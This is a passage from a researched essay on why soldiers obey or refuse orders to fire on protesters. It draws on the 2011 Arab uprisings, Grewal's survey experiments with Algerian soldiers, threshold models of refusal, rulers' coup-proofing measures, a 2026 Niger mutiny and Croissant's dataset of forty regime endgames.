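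Mubarak's concessions failed, and only a massacre could have cleared the square. The Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a body of senior officers under Field Marshal Hussein Tantawi, chose to sacrifice the president instead. On 10 February it issued a communiqué that announced it was in open-ended session and did not mention Mubarak. Chatham House's *Egypt's Military Council and the Transition to Democracy* recounts that senior officers forced him to resign the next day. The council then took charge of the country.

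MERIP argues that Egypt's generals held back from using force against protesters because they could not count on their soldiers. Junior and mid-ranking officers earned $333 to $414 a month, about as much as a Cairo taxi driver, and received little of the money that went to senior officers. One colonel promised demonstrators that he would cut off his hands before firing a bullet. On 10 February, Major Ahmad Shouman alarmed the military council by publicly joining the uprising. A retired major general said in 2012 that these officers would have disobeyed an order to shoot, because Egyptian officers "are not psychologically prepared to kill civilians".

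Barany thinks many Egyptian soldiers would probably have refused to fire on the crowd if the generals had told them to, but the generals seem never to have given that order. The state news agency later quoted Tantawi as saying "We were not asked to fire at the people", according to International Business Times' *Egypt's Army Was Not Ordered to Fire at Protesters*. Tantawi had been Mubarak's defence minister for 20 years and had reasons to protect him, so his statement doesn't settle whether Mubarak gave such an order. Barany says that Mubarak did order force, but even in Barany's account the troops never fired on the crowd.

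Egyptian soldiers did shoot protesters in 2013. On 3 July the military, now led by General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, removed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president and a senior member of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Morsi's supporters protested. Human Rights Watch's *All According to Plan* (2014) found that soldiers killed at least five of them outside the Republican Guard's headquarters in Cairo on 5 July, and that army units, with some police, killed 61 there on 8 July.

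On 14 August 2013 security forces broke up a sit-in by Morsi's supporters at Rab'a al-Adawiya Square and killed at least 817 people. The police led the attack, while the army secured the entrances, drove some of the bulldozers, flew some of the helicopters and opened a neighbouring base to snipers. Croissant and colleagues list Egypt in 2013 as a coup, which covers the army's removal of Morsi but not its role in this attack.

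The retired general's view of Egyptian officers no longer held that summer. In *Why Algeria's army abandoned Bouteflika*, Grewal attributes the change to who was in the crowd. Largely secular soldiers were facing Islamists in 2013, whereas in 2011 they had faced people much like themselves. The army had helped create that distance by rejecting, for decades, cadets with a close relative in the Brotherhood.

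But the generals' interests had changed too. In 2011 they could keep their position by giving up Mubarak, while in 2013 the protesters wanted to reverse the generals' own seizure of power. Both changes made shooting more likely, and the Egyptian case alone is not enough to tell which mattered more. The police did most of the killing, so the death toll is weak evidence of what ordinary conscripts would have done.

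### Why Libya's split led to war and Yemen's to a deal

Muammar Qaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and then survived four attempts by fellow officers to remove him. *Mapping Qaddafi's Tribal Allegiances in Libya* describes how he neglected the regular army and built a parallel one with better weapons, mainly to protect him from revolts and coups. His son Khamis led its best brigade, which had about 10,000 men, with tanks and rocket launchers.

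Protests began in Libya on 15 February 2011, and regular units in and around the eastern cities of Benghazi and Tobruk soon changed sides almost in their entirety. They included a special forces brigade known as the Thunderbolt, under General Abdul Fattah Younis, who was also Qaddafi's interior minister. On 20 February, members of the brigade told people in Benghazi that they had beaten Qaddafi's guard there, according to Al Arabiya's *Benghazi residents say told Gaddafi's guard defeated*. Large parts of the garrisons at Kufra, Misrata and Zawiya and in the Western Mountains also deserted.

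Channel 4 News' *Libya Gaddafi troops on the road to Benghazi* reported that the rebels claimed to have 8,000 regular troops, including 3,000 special forces. That would be about a tenth of Libya's 76,000 troops. The claim probably overstates the force the rebels could use, because many defectors went home and most of the fighters at the front had little or no military training.

Qaddafi tried to keep the rest of the regular army loyal with cash and threats. He purged commanders who hesitated and held the families of others hostage. Captured soldiers said their officers had told them they were going to fight foreign-inspired terrorists. The brigades run by his relatives needed less persuading. They drove the rebels back towards Benghazi, and DCAF thinks they might well have retaken the city if Western air strikes had not begun on 19 March. The rebels captured Tripoli in August and killed Qaddafi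 in October. Estimates of the death toll run to at least 30,000.

In Yemen the army's split divided the ruler's own clan. President Ali Abdullah Saleh and General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar came from the same village. International Crisis Group's *Yemen's Military-Security Reform* (2013) recounts that when Saleh took office in 1978, their clansmen agreed that Mohsen would become president if Saleh was killed. But from about 2000 Saleh built up the Republican Guard under his son Ahmed Ali, partly with brigades taken from Mohsen. A retired officer believed that Saleh had also sent Mohsen to fight Huthi rebels in the north in 2004 in order to weaken him.

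On 18 March 2011 gunmen loyal to Saleh killed more than 50 protesters in Sanaa, the capital. Three days later Mohsen announced that he and his First Armoured Division would protect the demonstrators, and the commander of the eastern military zone quickly joined him, according to RUSI's *Regime Change in Yemen*. About a dozen generals defected, and soon most of the regular army supported the protests. The Republican Guard stayed largely intact, as did the Central Security Forces, which one of Saleh's nephews effectively ran.

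Nobody has a reliable count of the soldiers who left. Critical Threats' *Yemen Order of Battle* (2012) puts a Yemeni brigade at about 1,500 troops, but warns that commanders, who handed out the pay, often exaggerated their troop numbers. Both sides also recruited heavily. Soldiers told International Crisis Group that Mohsen's division added 17,000 to 20,000 men and the Republican Guard 15,000 to 46,000. One said that Mohsen paid his recruits from his normal military budget, which the government never cut off.

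Saleh still had the stronger conventional forces. A single Guard brigade held most of the high ground around Sanaa and all of the country's T-80 tanks. But tribal fighters pinned down other Guard brigades outside the city, and Mohsen had troops inside it. Most of the protesters remained peaceful, and Saleh would almost certainly have lost more units and more foreign support if he had launched an all-out attack on them. Neither side could win, and in November 2011 Saleh signed a plan drawn up by the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of neighbouring monarchies, and handed power to his deputy in return for immunity at home. Libya's rebels had less reason to settle, because although they were losing until Western aircraft intervened, they could then win outright.

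Croissant and colleagues label both countries "repression" because both rulers found troops who would attack the protesters. The label does not reflect the loss of whole units, which is a large part of why both rulers fell.

Other researchers classify the cases differently. Barany classifies Libya's and Yemen's armies as divided, while Springborg, in *Arab Militaries*, groups Libya's with Syria's as forces that stayed largely loyal despite widespread defections. Much of this disagreement is about whether "Libya's army" means the neglected regular units or the brigades that Qaddafi's family commanded.

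### Syria and Bahrain

Protests gathered strength in Syria in the second half of March 2011. President Bashar al-Assad's army put them down with tanks and snipers. It began using helicopter gunships in June, and in August warships shelled the port of Latakia. By late 2011 UN officials estimated that more than 3,000 people had died.

Most Syrian conscripts were Sunni Muslims, like most Syrians, but the Assad family belongs to the Alawites, a religious minority of about 12 to 15 percent of the population. Alawites made up an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the officer corps and filled the best units. Most air force pilots were Sunni, but mainly Alawite ground crews and intelligence officers kept them in check. The army had also killed tens of thousands of people while crushing a revolt in the city of Hama in 1982, which gave its leaders reason to fear a new government.

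In Syria, soldiers who did not want to take part in the killing mostly had to desert individually. Deserters told human rights investigators that their superiors had sent them to fight "terrorists" and then ordered them to shoot unarmed protesters. Officers executed some who refused. From mid-2011 more soldiers deserted, most of them Sunnis, and some formed the Free Syrian Army. But Assad's core units were still fighting for him when the civil war began, and he stayed in power until rebels reached Damascus in December 2024.

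In Bahrain, the protests that began on 14 February came mostly from Shia Muslims, who make up at least two-thirds of the population. The Sunni royal family did not allow Shias into its army of about 8,200, and relatives of the king, Hamad bin Isa al-Khalifa, held the top commands. According to the Bahrain Centre for Human Rights, up to 90 percent of the Special Security Forces, a paramilitary force, were foreigners. The security services recruited foreigners mainly from Syria, Jordan and Yemen.

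On 17 February the security forces attacked protesters at Pearl Roundabout in Manama, Bahrain's capital, while many were asleep, and killed at least five. The crowds came back larger. In mid-March the king declared a state of emergency, and about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police officers from the United Arab Emirates arrived to help. The security forces then cleared the roundabout, killing another five people. Neither Barany nor DCAF reports any defections.

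The Gulf troops gave the king more men and showed that his neighbours would back him, but his own forces had been willing to kill protesters a month before those troops arrived. In 2011, foreign recruits were about as close as a ruler could get to soldiers with no ties to the crowd. Qaddafi wanted such men too, and reportedly paid his mercenaries €500 a day. One of his captured colonels said that a main part of the mercenaries' job was to stop regular soldiers from defecting.

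### Armies and crowds

Across the six countries, who served in an army and what its leaders stood to lose were better guides to the outcome than the size of the crowds. Crowds grew in both Cairo and Manama, but Egypt's generals removed Mubarak while Bahrain's king sent for reinforcements. Human Rights Watch estimated from satellite photographs that about 85,000 people were at the Rab'a sit-in in Cairo one night in August 2013, roughly as many as marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The Egyptian authorities attacked the sit-in expecting thousands of deaths.

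Crowd size mattered more at an earlier stage, when large crowds wore out the police in Tunisia and Egypt and left their presidents dependent on soldiers. All this is a judgement from a handful of cases, since none of these studies measured the crowds consistently.

Grewal's survey of 72 retired Tunisian officers gives more direct evidence that an army's make-up matters. Officers from the country's neglected interior, where the uprising began, were almost twice as likely to side with protesters as those from the coast, according to ffm-online. Their answers may not match what they would do under orders, but differences between countries cannot explain the result because they had all served in the same army.

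Much the same Egyptian army spared one crowd in 2011 and fired on another in 2013, so Egypt fits the claim only if make-up means how closely soldiers resemble the particular crowd they face. The generals' interests are also easier to identify in hindsight. An observer in January 2011 would have expected their wealth and privileges to lead them to defend Mubarak. Barany quotes an expert who had written, about a decade earlier, that even the region's most professional militaries would intervene to preserve the status quo. In a way Egypt's generals did so, because they gave up the president to keep nearly everything else.

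Yemen is a harder test. Saleh had filled the senior ranks with his own clansmen, and Mohsen, the defector who hurt him most, was one of them. Observers might have expected Mohsen to stay loyal because of those shared origins, or to defect because of his long rivalry with Saleh's son. But the rivalry was a decade old and he defected only after the killings of 18 March, so the protesters at least determined when he left. The commanders who stayed to the end were mostly Saleh's son and nephews, who owed their positions to him and could expect to lose them when he left power.

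## What makes soldiers refuse, and how do rulers try to prevent it?

Four things seem to matter most when soldiers decide whether to obey an order to fire on a crowd. Most people find it hard to shoot someone who is unarmed. Soldiers may have friends and relatives among the protesters, or see the protesters as people like themselves. The military has interests of its own, which the ruler's fall could help or harm. And soldiers try to guess what other soldiers will do and who will win, because they don't want to be the only one who refused, or the last to defend a ruler who has already fled. All four were present in the uprisings of 1989 and 2011, but usually several at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. More direct evidence comes from Algeria, where a political scientist questioned soldiers during an uprising.

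### A survey taken during an uprising

Algerians held mass protests every Friday from 22 February 2019 until the pandemic lockdown of March 2020. The protests began because President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, almost fully paralysed since a stroke in 2013, was standing for a fifth term. On 2 April the army's chief of staff, General Ahmed Gaid Salah, called for Bouteflika's immediate removal, and the president resigned two hours later. The protesters then began protesting against the generals, but soldiers never fired on them, and only one protester died that year. The same army had killed hundreds when it put down riots in 1988.

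Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, recruited Algerian soldiers through Facebook because interviewing them in person would have put the interviewers in danger. From April 2019 to February 2020, two advertisements invited Algerians to take an academic survey about their country's politics. One was shown to adult users in general and the other to 1.8 million people whom Facebook had identified as interested in the military or working for it. Anyone who finished could claim phone credit worth less than a dollar, but two-thirds did not claim it. The survey was completed by 18,744 people, 3,993 of whom said they had served in the military.

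Some respondents might have been lying, so Grewal removed everyone whose answers did not fit together, such as conscripts who claimed to be officers, serving soldiers who said they were unemployed, and captains in their early twenties. Grewal also removed people who answered incorrectly when asked whether a sergeant outranks a corporal, and 716 who gave no rank. That left 2,235 people: 680 ordinary soldiers, 1,073 non-commissioned officers, 412 junior officers and 70 senior officers.

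Grewal asked respondents to suppose that military personnel were ordered to repress the protesters. Of the 2,235 respondents, 73.5 percent expected the military to refuse, 10.5 percent expected it to agree, and 16 percent were neutral.

The 73.5 percent is probably too high for the whole army. Soldiers who will answer a foreign university's questions about politics are likely less attached to the regime than those who won't, and most of Grewal's respondents supported the protests. Only a third of them were still serving. Almost all of the survey period also fell after Bouteflika's resignation, when respondents had already seen the army hold back for weeks or months. But the survey missed soldiers too poor to have internet access, which may have lowered the figure, since Grewal expects that they were even less willing to repress.

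Grewal deliberately asked what "the military" would do, not what the respondents would do themselves. Admitting that you would disobey orders, or that you would shoot protesters, is risky, and a question about others is safer to answer. But the answers are predictions, and a sergeant who would fire could still predict that the army would not. It is also unclear whether respondents had in mind generals declining the order or privates ignoring it. Answers to two further questions suggest that many were thinking of the lower ranks. 84 percent agreed that soldiers would not repress the protesters because they were brothers, and 71 percent agreed that soldiers would not fire on their countrymen even if officers wished to preserve the system.

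Comparisons between groups of respondents are more reliable than the overall percentages, because most of these biases affect every group alike. Before asking about repression, Grewal randomly divided respondents into five groups of about 330. One group read nothing, and each of the others read a short factual reminder about the protests or foreign reactions to them. If a group's answers then differed from those of the group that read nothing, the reminder was the likely cause.

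### Shooting unarmed people

Grewal asked respondents how violent they thought the protests were, but did not test the effect of violence in an experiment. About 85 percent called the protests completely nonviolent, and these respondents were about 10 percentage points more likely than the rest to expect the army to hold back. Among senior officers, the gap was about 35 points. Grewal argues that senior officers have the most to protect, and that violence by protesters helps them justify shooting to subordinates who would otherwise object.

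That explanation is plausible, but the figure for senior officers is weak evidence for it. If the 70 senior officers saw the protests much as everyone else did, only about ten of them thought there had been any violence. The wish for a crackdown could also come first, since an officer who already wants one has a reason to describe the crowd as violent.

Whether a campaign is violent also affects what disloyal soldiers do. Dahl and colleagues linked nonviolent campaigns to shirking and violent ones to desertion and side-switching. They also found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to set off large-scale disloyalty, but the effect disappeared when they counted disloyalty of any size. This difference may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether nonviolence wins soldiers over.

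Soldiers can avoid shooting at a peaceful crowd by shirking, which lets them stay in the army and keep their pay. Against armed rebels, shirking can get them killed, so leaving becomes more attractive, especially if they have a safe route out and an organised rebel force to join.

### Ties to the crowd

Protesters often judge an army by whether it drafts its soldiers. Yassine Ayari, the Tunisian blogger who said he had made up the story of General Ammar's refusal, argued in 2011 that the army would not intervene because its soldiers were ordinary people from working-class districts, drafted for a year and not trained in repression. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, tested whether others reasoned this way by reminding some members of the public during the Algerian protests that the army consisted largely of conscripts. Those people then expected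 less repression and said they were more willing to protest. They thought officers might want to defend the regime but conscripts would resist orders to do so.

Cebul and Grewal also compared countries between 1945 and 2013. Conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given year. It was also associated with larger protests, more defections and more successful campaigns. This does not prove that conscripts are more reluctant to shoot, because if activists believe that conscripts will hold back, more of them will turn out, and a larger crowd is harder for any soldiers to disperse. Either way, a ruler who drafts soldiers to deter foreign enemies gets an army that is less useful against an uprising, and probably faces more uprisings.

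In Grewal's survey of military personnel, one group read a reminder of the protesters' chant that the army and the people are brothers, which 99 percent of respondents had already heard. Overall, the reminder made no difference to whether respondents expected restraint, but conscripts who read it were about 10 points more likely to expect it, and volunteers about 8 points less likely. Grewal suggests that the chant makes conscripts think about their similarities to the protesters and volunteers about their differences.

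Only about 110 conscripts can have read the reminder, so the 10-point figure is a rough estimate. The difference between conscripts and volunteers is statistically clearer. The reminder also did worse among people still in uniform. Grewal estimates its effect at plus 2 or 3 points among former personnel and minus 11 among those still serving. This is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to win over an army with slogans, because only serving soldiers can be ordered to shoot. Grewal thinks, reasonably, that people who have returned to civilian life may find the slogan more convincing.

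Chanting is also a mild way to approach soldiers. In Beijing in May 1989, students spent three days feeding and arguing with soldiers in a stranded convoy. A sentence in an online survey cannot reproduce that kind of personal contact, so the experiment may understate its effect.

### What the army stands to lose

Another group in Grewal's experiment read that opposition politicians had united to call for democratic control over the armed forces. The call threatened the army, which had dominated Algerian politics since independence, but only 20 percent of respondents had heard of it. Reading about it lowered expectations of restraint by about 11 points among officers and non-commissioned officers. It had no effect on ordinary soldiers, who have little to lose from civilian control because they gain little from the army's political power.

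An opposition can try to appeal to these interests. In Benin in 1989, the opposition used a national dialogue to persuade the army that it would be better off under democracy, partly because a new government would disband a rival paramilitary force and give the army its equipment.

Armies also depend on the countries that arm and train them. Reminding respondents that Russia, Algeria's main arms supplier, had expressed concern about the protests made them about 7 points less likely to expect restraint. A reminder that the United Nations supported a peaceful transition had no detectable effect. Algeria's generals have a long record of ignoring foreign advice, so a supplier's opinion could matter more elsewhere. Egypt's army, for instance, stood to lose American aid in 2011, when Washington was urging it not to attack protesters.

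Soldiers may also hold back because they remember what followed an earlier intervention. In 1992 Algeria's generals cancelled an election that an Islamist party was about to win, and the civil war that followed killed more than 200,000 people. In retrospect, 45 percent of Grewal's sample opposed the coup and 12 percent supported it. Opponents were about 5 points more likely to expect restraint in 2019, but only if they were old enough to have lived through the war.

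None of these effects is large enough to have reversed the army's behaviour in Algeria, where respondents who expected refusal outnumbered those who expected obedience by about seven to one. But months of hearing protesters demand that the generals go could have a much bigger effect than reading one sentence. Expectations of repression rose slightly over the year as the chants became more hostile to the army.

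### What other soldiers will do

A soldier who refuses alone may go to prison or face a firing squad, but if the whole army refuses, the ruler will probably lose power and be unable to punish anyone. Soldiers therefore have to guess how many others will join them and which side will win, because the winner will decide who counts as a traitor. Researchers call it bandwagoning when soldiers abandon a ruler because they expect the ruler to lose.

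Soldiers can guess wrong about who will win. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* points out that they may take the shooting of unarmed people as a sign that a movement is finished, when such killings often bring it more supporters. Their guess can also be self-fulfilling, since a ruler is likely to lose if all his soldiers expect him to.

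The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out a simple model of this kind of decision in 1978, using rioters as the main example. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will join in. The same model works for military units. Suppose a ruler orders ten units to clear a square, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first unit refuses whatever the others do. Its refusal is enough for the second unit to refuse, their two refusals are enough for the third, and so on until all ten have refused.

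Now suppose the second unit is slightly more cautious and has a threshold of 2 instead of 1. The first unit still refuses, but the second and third are both waiting for two refusals and can see only one. Neither refuses, nor does any unit after them, so nine of the ten units obey.

| Situation | Thresholds of the ten units | Units that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Original army | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
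| Second unit slightly more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| The same cautious army, after a false report that two units have refused | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Original army, with the first unit replaced by one that never refuses | never, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |

The average threshold is 4.5 in the original army and 4.6 in the cautious one, so a survey would find almost no difference between them. Yet the original army deserts its ruler completely, while the cautious one loses a single unit. This is a reason not to treat a survey like Grewal's as a prediction, even if the sample were perfect. It also helps explain how a regime can look secure until a few days before it falls.

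In the example, a ruler can keep nine units from refusing with only one change near the start of the chain. The ruler could find out which unit is most likely to refuse and keep it away from the square, or place a reliable unit near the start of the chain, either a loyal guard or, in future, a set of machines. Hiding the first refusal works equally well, since a unit cannot count refusals it has not heard about. General Xu Qinxian's superiors did much of this in Beijing in 1989, when they removed him from command and cut off his contact with his officers. False reports can have the opposite effect, as in Tunisia, where some police officers gave up because they believed a made-up story about the army.

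The model treats all units as equally important, but a ruler would be far more alarmed if a palace guard refused orders than if a supply battalion did. It also assumes that each refusal encourages the next, but in Beijing, rumours that the 38th Army's officers had resigned made at least one soldier in another army expect to have to fight them. Thresholds can also change suddenly, and the death of Romania's defence minister in December 1989 probably lowered many of them at once.

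### How rulers try to keep soldiers obedient

Rulers usually combine several measures, each of which addresses only some causes of refusal. Many of these measures began as coup-proofing, which makes it harder for the military to overthrow the ruler.

| Measure | Cause of refusal it works on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Telling soldiers that the protesters are terrorists or criminals | Moral cost | Soldiers may stop believing it when they meet the crowd |
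| Privileges | The military's interests | Most of the benefits go to senior officers |
| Ethnic stacking | Ties to the crowd; the military's interests | Does little against protesters from the ruler's own group |
| Counterbalancing | Expectations about other soldiers | Neglected forces resent the ruler |
| Specialised units | Expectations about who will win | Well-trained, well-equipped forces are also better able to stage a coup |
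| Units from distant regions | Ties to the crowd | They take time to arrive, and their commanders may have doubts too |
| Foreign troops | Ties to the crowd; expectations about who will win | They answer to another government |

Giving soldiers privileges is among the most common ways rulers try to keep them loyal, and its effects are among the least predictable. Algeria's army was rich and powerful in both 1988 and 2019, but it attacked protesters in 1988 and spared them in 2019. Egypt's army, also rich and powerful, spared protesters in 2011 and attacked them in 2013. Part of the reason is that most of the money goes to senior officers. In Grewal's sample, 60 percent of senior officers lived in households with more than 100,000 dinars a month, compared with 14 percent of ordinary soldiers. Senior officers were also much less likely to support the protests. A ruler who pays generals well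 may therefore keep their loyalty without securing that of the ranks below them.

Ethnic stacking, which means filling the forces with members of the ruler's own ethnic or religious group, has worked better for rulers. It weakens soldiers' ties to a crowd from another group and gives them reason to fear what a new government would do to them. Grewal argues that nonviolence and friendly chants do little to sway such armies, because the soldiers see protesters from the other group as a threat however they behave. The armies of Syria and Bahrain fit this argument well. But stacking works only when the protesters come from a different group, and in Yemen it did not stop a clansman of President Saleh from defecting.

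Stacking also affects the soldiers it leaves out. *Why Rebels Stop Fighting*, an article about desertion from armed groups, notes that armies have higher desertion rates in countries that discriminate by ethnicity. In Syria, most deserters were Sunnis in an army run mainly by Alawites. A ruler from a small minority can fill the officer corps and the best units with trusted people but may still need everyone else for the rank and file.

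Counterbalancing means building rival armed forces so that each can check the others. It often seems to do harm during an uprising, even though the threat of attack by loyal forces should discourage a unit from turning on the ruler. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces were more likely to defect under rulers who had used a broad set of coup-proofing measures. A ruler who fears a coup tends to promote officers for loyalty instead of ability, move commanders around, discourage joint training and underequip the regular army. These measures make it harder for officers to plot together, but they also leave units that resent the ruler, get less supervision and doubt that they could win.

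The effect of counterbalancing may depend on how much of it a ruler does. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) describes earlier research by Lutscher in which defection was more likely at low and high levels of counterbalancing than at moderate levels. A moderate amount may be enough to frighten would-be defectors without ruining the army.

### Does it help to have specialists?

Dworschak argues that a ruler can also divide the forces to train each part for a particular job. India has a low risk of a coup, but it still has an army that prepares for war with Pakistan and other forces for fighting insurgents. Specialists should be less likely to defect because they know how to deal with an uprising and so expect to win. For example, in Tunisia under Habib Bourguiba, Ben Ali's predecessor, the army was well funded and had a large interior ministry force to deal with unrest first. The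 soldiers resented having to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but there are no accounts of insubordination.

To test this, Dworschak studied 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006, counting each year of a campaign as a separate case. Part of the security forces openly joined the opposition in 22 percent of the cases with a recorded outcome. Dworschak scored each country's specialisation with the formula 2√j + Σs², where j is the number of forces able to fight on the ground and s is each force's share of the total personnel. He included the second term, which is larger when the forces differ in size, because a small force beside a big one is more likely to be a specialist unit than a rival.

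A country with a single army scores 3, the minimum. A country with five forces, one with about 70 percent of the personnel and the other four equal in size, scores about 5, which Dworschak treats as a medium level. For an average country with a very low risk of a coup, Dworschak's statistical model predicts a 76 percent chance of defection in a given year at a score of 3 and a 14 percent chance at a score of 5.

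That is a huge drop, but it is predicted for an unusual kind of country, and few rulers could expect to match it. The result depends heavily on the risk of a coup. The table below gives the published estimate and two rough calculations from Dworschak's coefficients, with everything else about the country held constant.

| Risk of a coup | Chance of defection with minimal specialisation | With moderate specialisation |
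|---|---|---|
| Very low (Dworschak's published estimate) | 76% | 14% |
| Median for the countries studied | about 42% | about 16% |
| Very high | about 3% | about 21% |

Where the risk of a coup is very high, dividing the forces makes defection more likely, though this finding is less certain than the finding that division reduces defection where the risk is low. Dworschak interprets this to mean that the extra forces in high-risk countries are mostly there to watch each other. The formula doesn't distinguish these forces from others, because it includes only the number and size of forces, not what they train for. Autocrats who fear their generals are therefore the least likely to benefit from dividing their forces.

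Dworschak also counts forces as defecting only if they openly side with the opposition, which leaves out shirking. A specialised riot force might never join the protesters but still stand aside when the crowd becomes too big. The study is therefore better evidence that specialised forces do not change sides than that they will always shoot.

### Soldiers from far away

A ruler who cannot trust local soldiers can bring in troops from farther away. Soldiers from a distant province are unlikely to have relatives in the crowd and may not even speak its dialect. China's leaders brought in troops from other regions before their second attempt to take Tiananmen Square, but it is hard to say how much the distance helped. The 38th Army, based fairly close to Beijing, shot its way into the city, while a divisional commander in the 39th, based in the north-east, pretended that his radio had broken.

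Rulers can go further by using foreign troops, who have no relatives in the crowd and no career to protect under the next government. Foreign troops also change what local soldiers expect, since a unit that turns against the ruler may have to fight the foreigners too. A mutiny in Niger in August 2026 tested this, although the soldiers mutinied over how a war was going, not over orders to fire on protesters.

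General Abdourahamane Tchiani seized power in Niger in 2023, promising to make the country safer from jihadist insurgents. Instead the attacks got worse, and one reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers about a week before some of the army mutinied. On the night of 28 August, young soldiers took some of their comrades hostage at an air base beside the airport in Niamey, the capital. Other mutineers exchanged fire with loyal forces near the presidential palace. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports that the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard sent to fight them and held out at the base until Russia's Africa Corps joined the fight against them on the ground and from the air.

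The Africa Corps, which belongs to the Russian defence ministry, has only an estimated 200 to 300 people in Niger. According to analysts in ABC News' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026), the fighting could have gone either way until the corps intervened. Russia's ambassador also gave it much of the credit. Moscow has an obvious interest in saying so, but the analysts and diplomats who spoke to reporters broadly agreed. A few hundred foreigners were enough because the two sides were closely matched, and they would matter less if a whole army turned on its ruler. allAfrica's *Algeria Sends Fighter Jets to Niger After a Failed Military Coup* (2026) reports that Algeria then sent four fighter jets to the same air base, which gave Tchiani a second foreign backer.

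Tchiani's way of protecting himself may have helped cause the mutiny. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026), an opinion article, argues that Niger in effect has two armies. The presidential guard, which Tchiani used to command, gets the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units near the borders suffer a large share of the deaths. The guard fought for him and the front-line soldiers rebelled, much as research on counterbalancing would predict. In September Tchiani replaced the army's chief of staff, but this does little to relieve soldiers' shortages of ammunition and reinforcements.

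A ruler who relies on foreign troops also needs their government to keep wanting the same outcome. Russia was willing to fight for Tchiani in 2026, but in 1989 the Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks because Moscow had told them to.

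## How often does military refusal bring a ruler down?

Rulers nearly always lose office soon after their army stops defending them, but they often lose it even when the army obeys. In the forty endgames that Croissant and colleagues identified, 19 of the 21 rulers whose armies defected were out of office within a year, as were 12 of the 19 whose armies attacked the protesters. Refusal probably makes a ruler's fall more likely, but it is hard to tell by how much, and the most quoted figures are easy to misread.

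### The forty endgames

From an existing dataset of resistance campaigns, Croissant and colleagues selected the mostly nonviolent ones that had at least 1,000 participants, opposed the government and demanded a change of regime or of its basic institutions. The dataset ended in 2006, so they searched other sources for campaigns up to 2014. They excluded protests against democracies. They also excluded campaigns that had met less than medium-scale repression, because they assumed that a ruler calls on the army only after the police have tried force and failed. They then studied each remaining case to check that the protests had threatened the regime and that the police had lost control. Of 79 nonviolent campaigns for a change of regime or leader, 40 qualified.

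For each case they recorded the army's first decision, even if it later changed its mind. They counted a country as democratic if it scored at least +6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. Adding up their case list gives these totals:

| Army's first response | Cases | Leader left within a year | Transition to democracy within three years | Democracy after five years |
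|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 (63%) | 5 (26%) | 5 (26%) |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 (87%) | 12 (80%) | 12 (80%) |
| Coup | 6 | 6 (100%) | 2 (33%) | 1 of the 5 with data |
| All | 40 | 31 (78%) | 19 (48%) | 18 of the 39 with data |

The article refers at one point to fourteen loyalty shifts, but its case list has fifteen. South Korea appears twice, for 1960 and 1987, so fourteen may be the number of countries.

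A successful coup removes the ruler by definition, so the six coups are of little use in measuring the effect of refusal. Without them, 87 percent of rulers fell after a loyalty shift and 63 percent after repression. With so few cases, chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time even if the army's choice made no difference. It would produce a gap as large as the one in transitions to democracy only about once in 200 times.

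Some of the labels are also doubtful. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Tunisia count as loyalty shifts, although their armies probably never received an order to fire on the crowds. Romania counts as one too, although its army fired for days before it stopped. Without the first three countries, and with Romania in the repression group, 9 of 11 rulers fell after a loyalty shift (82 percent) and 13 of 20 after repression (65 percent), which reduces the gap from 24 percentage points to 17.

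### When the army obeys and the ruler falls anyway

Twelve rulers lost office within a year even though their armies had attacked the protesters. In Poland in 1970, the army and police shot striking shipyard workers, and the Communist Party's leaders then forced out their first secretary, Władysław Gomułka. Thailand's king intervened after soldiers killed demonstrators in 1973 and again in 1992, and both times the military ruler stepped down. In these cases, the soldiers did what the ruler wanted, but he lost the support of other powerful people because of the killings.

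In other cases the army obeyed at first and then stopped. Venezuela's crackdown in 1958 set off mutinies, and the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez fled after losing much of the military. In Mali in 1991, soldiers shot protesters for several days before a group of officers arrested President Moussa Traoré. The table also counts Libya and Yemen as repression, although both rulers lost whole units. Because the table records only the army's first decision, it does not show that at least four of the twelve rulers suffered serious defections before they fell.

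The system may also survive a leader's departure. Poland's communists governed for almost two decades after removing Gomułka, and Burma's army kept power after its longtime ruler stepped down in 1988. Only five of the nineteen endgames in which the army repressed protesters led to a transition to democracy within three years.

Only nine of the forty rulers lasted more than a year, and seven of those nine had armies that repressed the uprising. Just over a third of all the rulers whose armies repressed lasted that long. The armies of the other two, Ramiz Alia of Albania and Didier Ratsiraka of Madagascar, defected. Both men made large concessions and were out of office within about two years, after elections. So no ruler in the dataset kept power for long after the army defected.

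Most autocrats never face an endgame. According to one dataset that Croissant and colleagues cite, nonviolent mass protest brought down only 7 percent of the autocrats who lost power between 1950 and 2012. Coups by soldiers or other insiders brought down about a third. Since the 1980s, coups have become rarer and removals through protest more common, but over the whole period insiders were a much greater threat to rulers than protesters whom soldiers refused to shoot.

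The two dangers overlap, since mass protest can prompt a coup, as it did in Egypt in 2011. Losing office either way can be disastrous for the ruler. BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator's Endgame*, an earlier account of the forty cases, notes that almost half of the autocrats who lost office between 1946 and 2012 went to prison, fled their countries, or were executed or assassinated.

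### What "46 times" and "60 percent" measure

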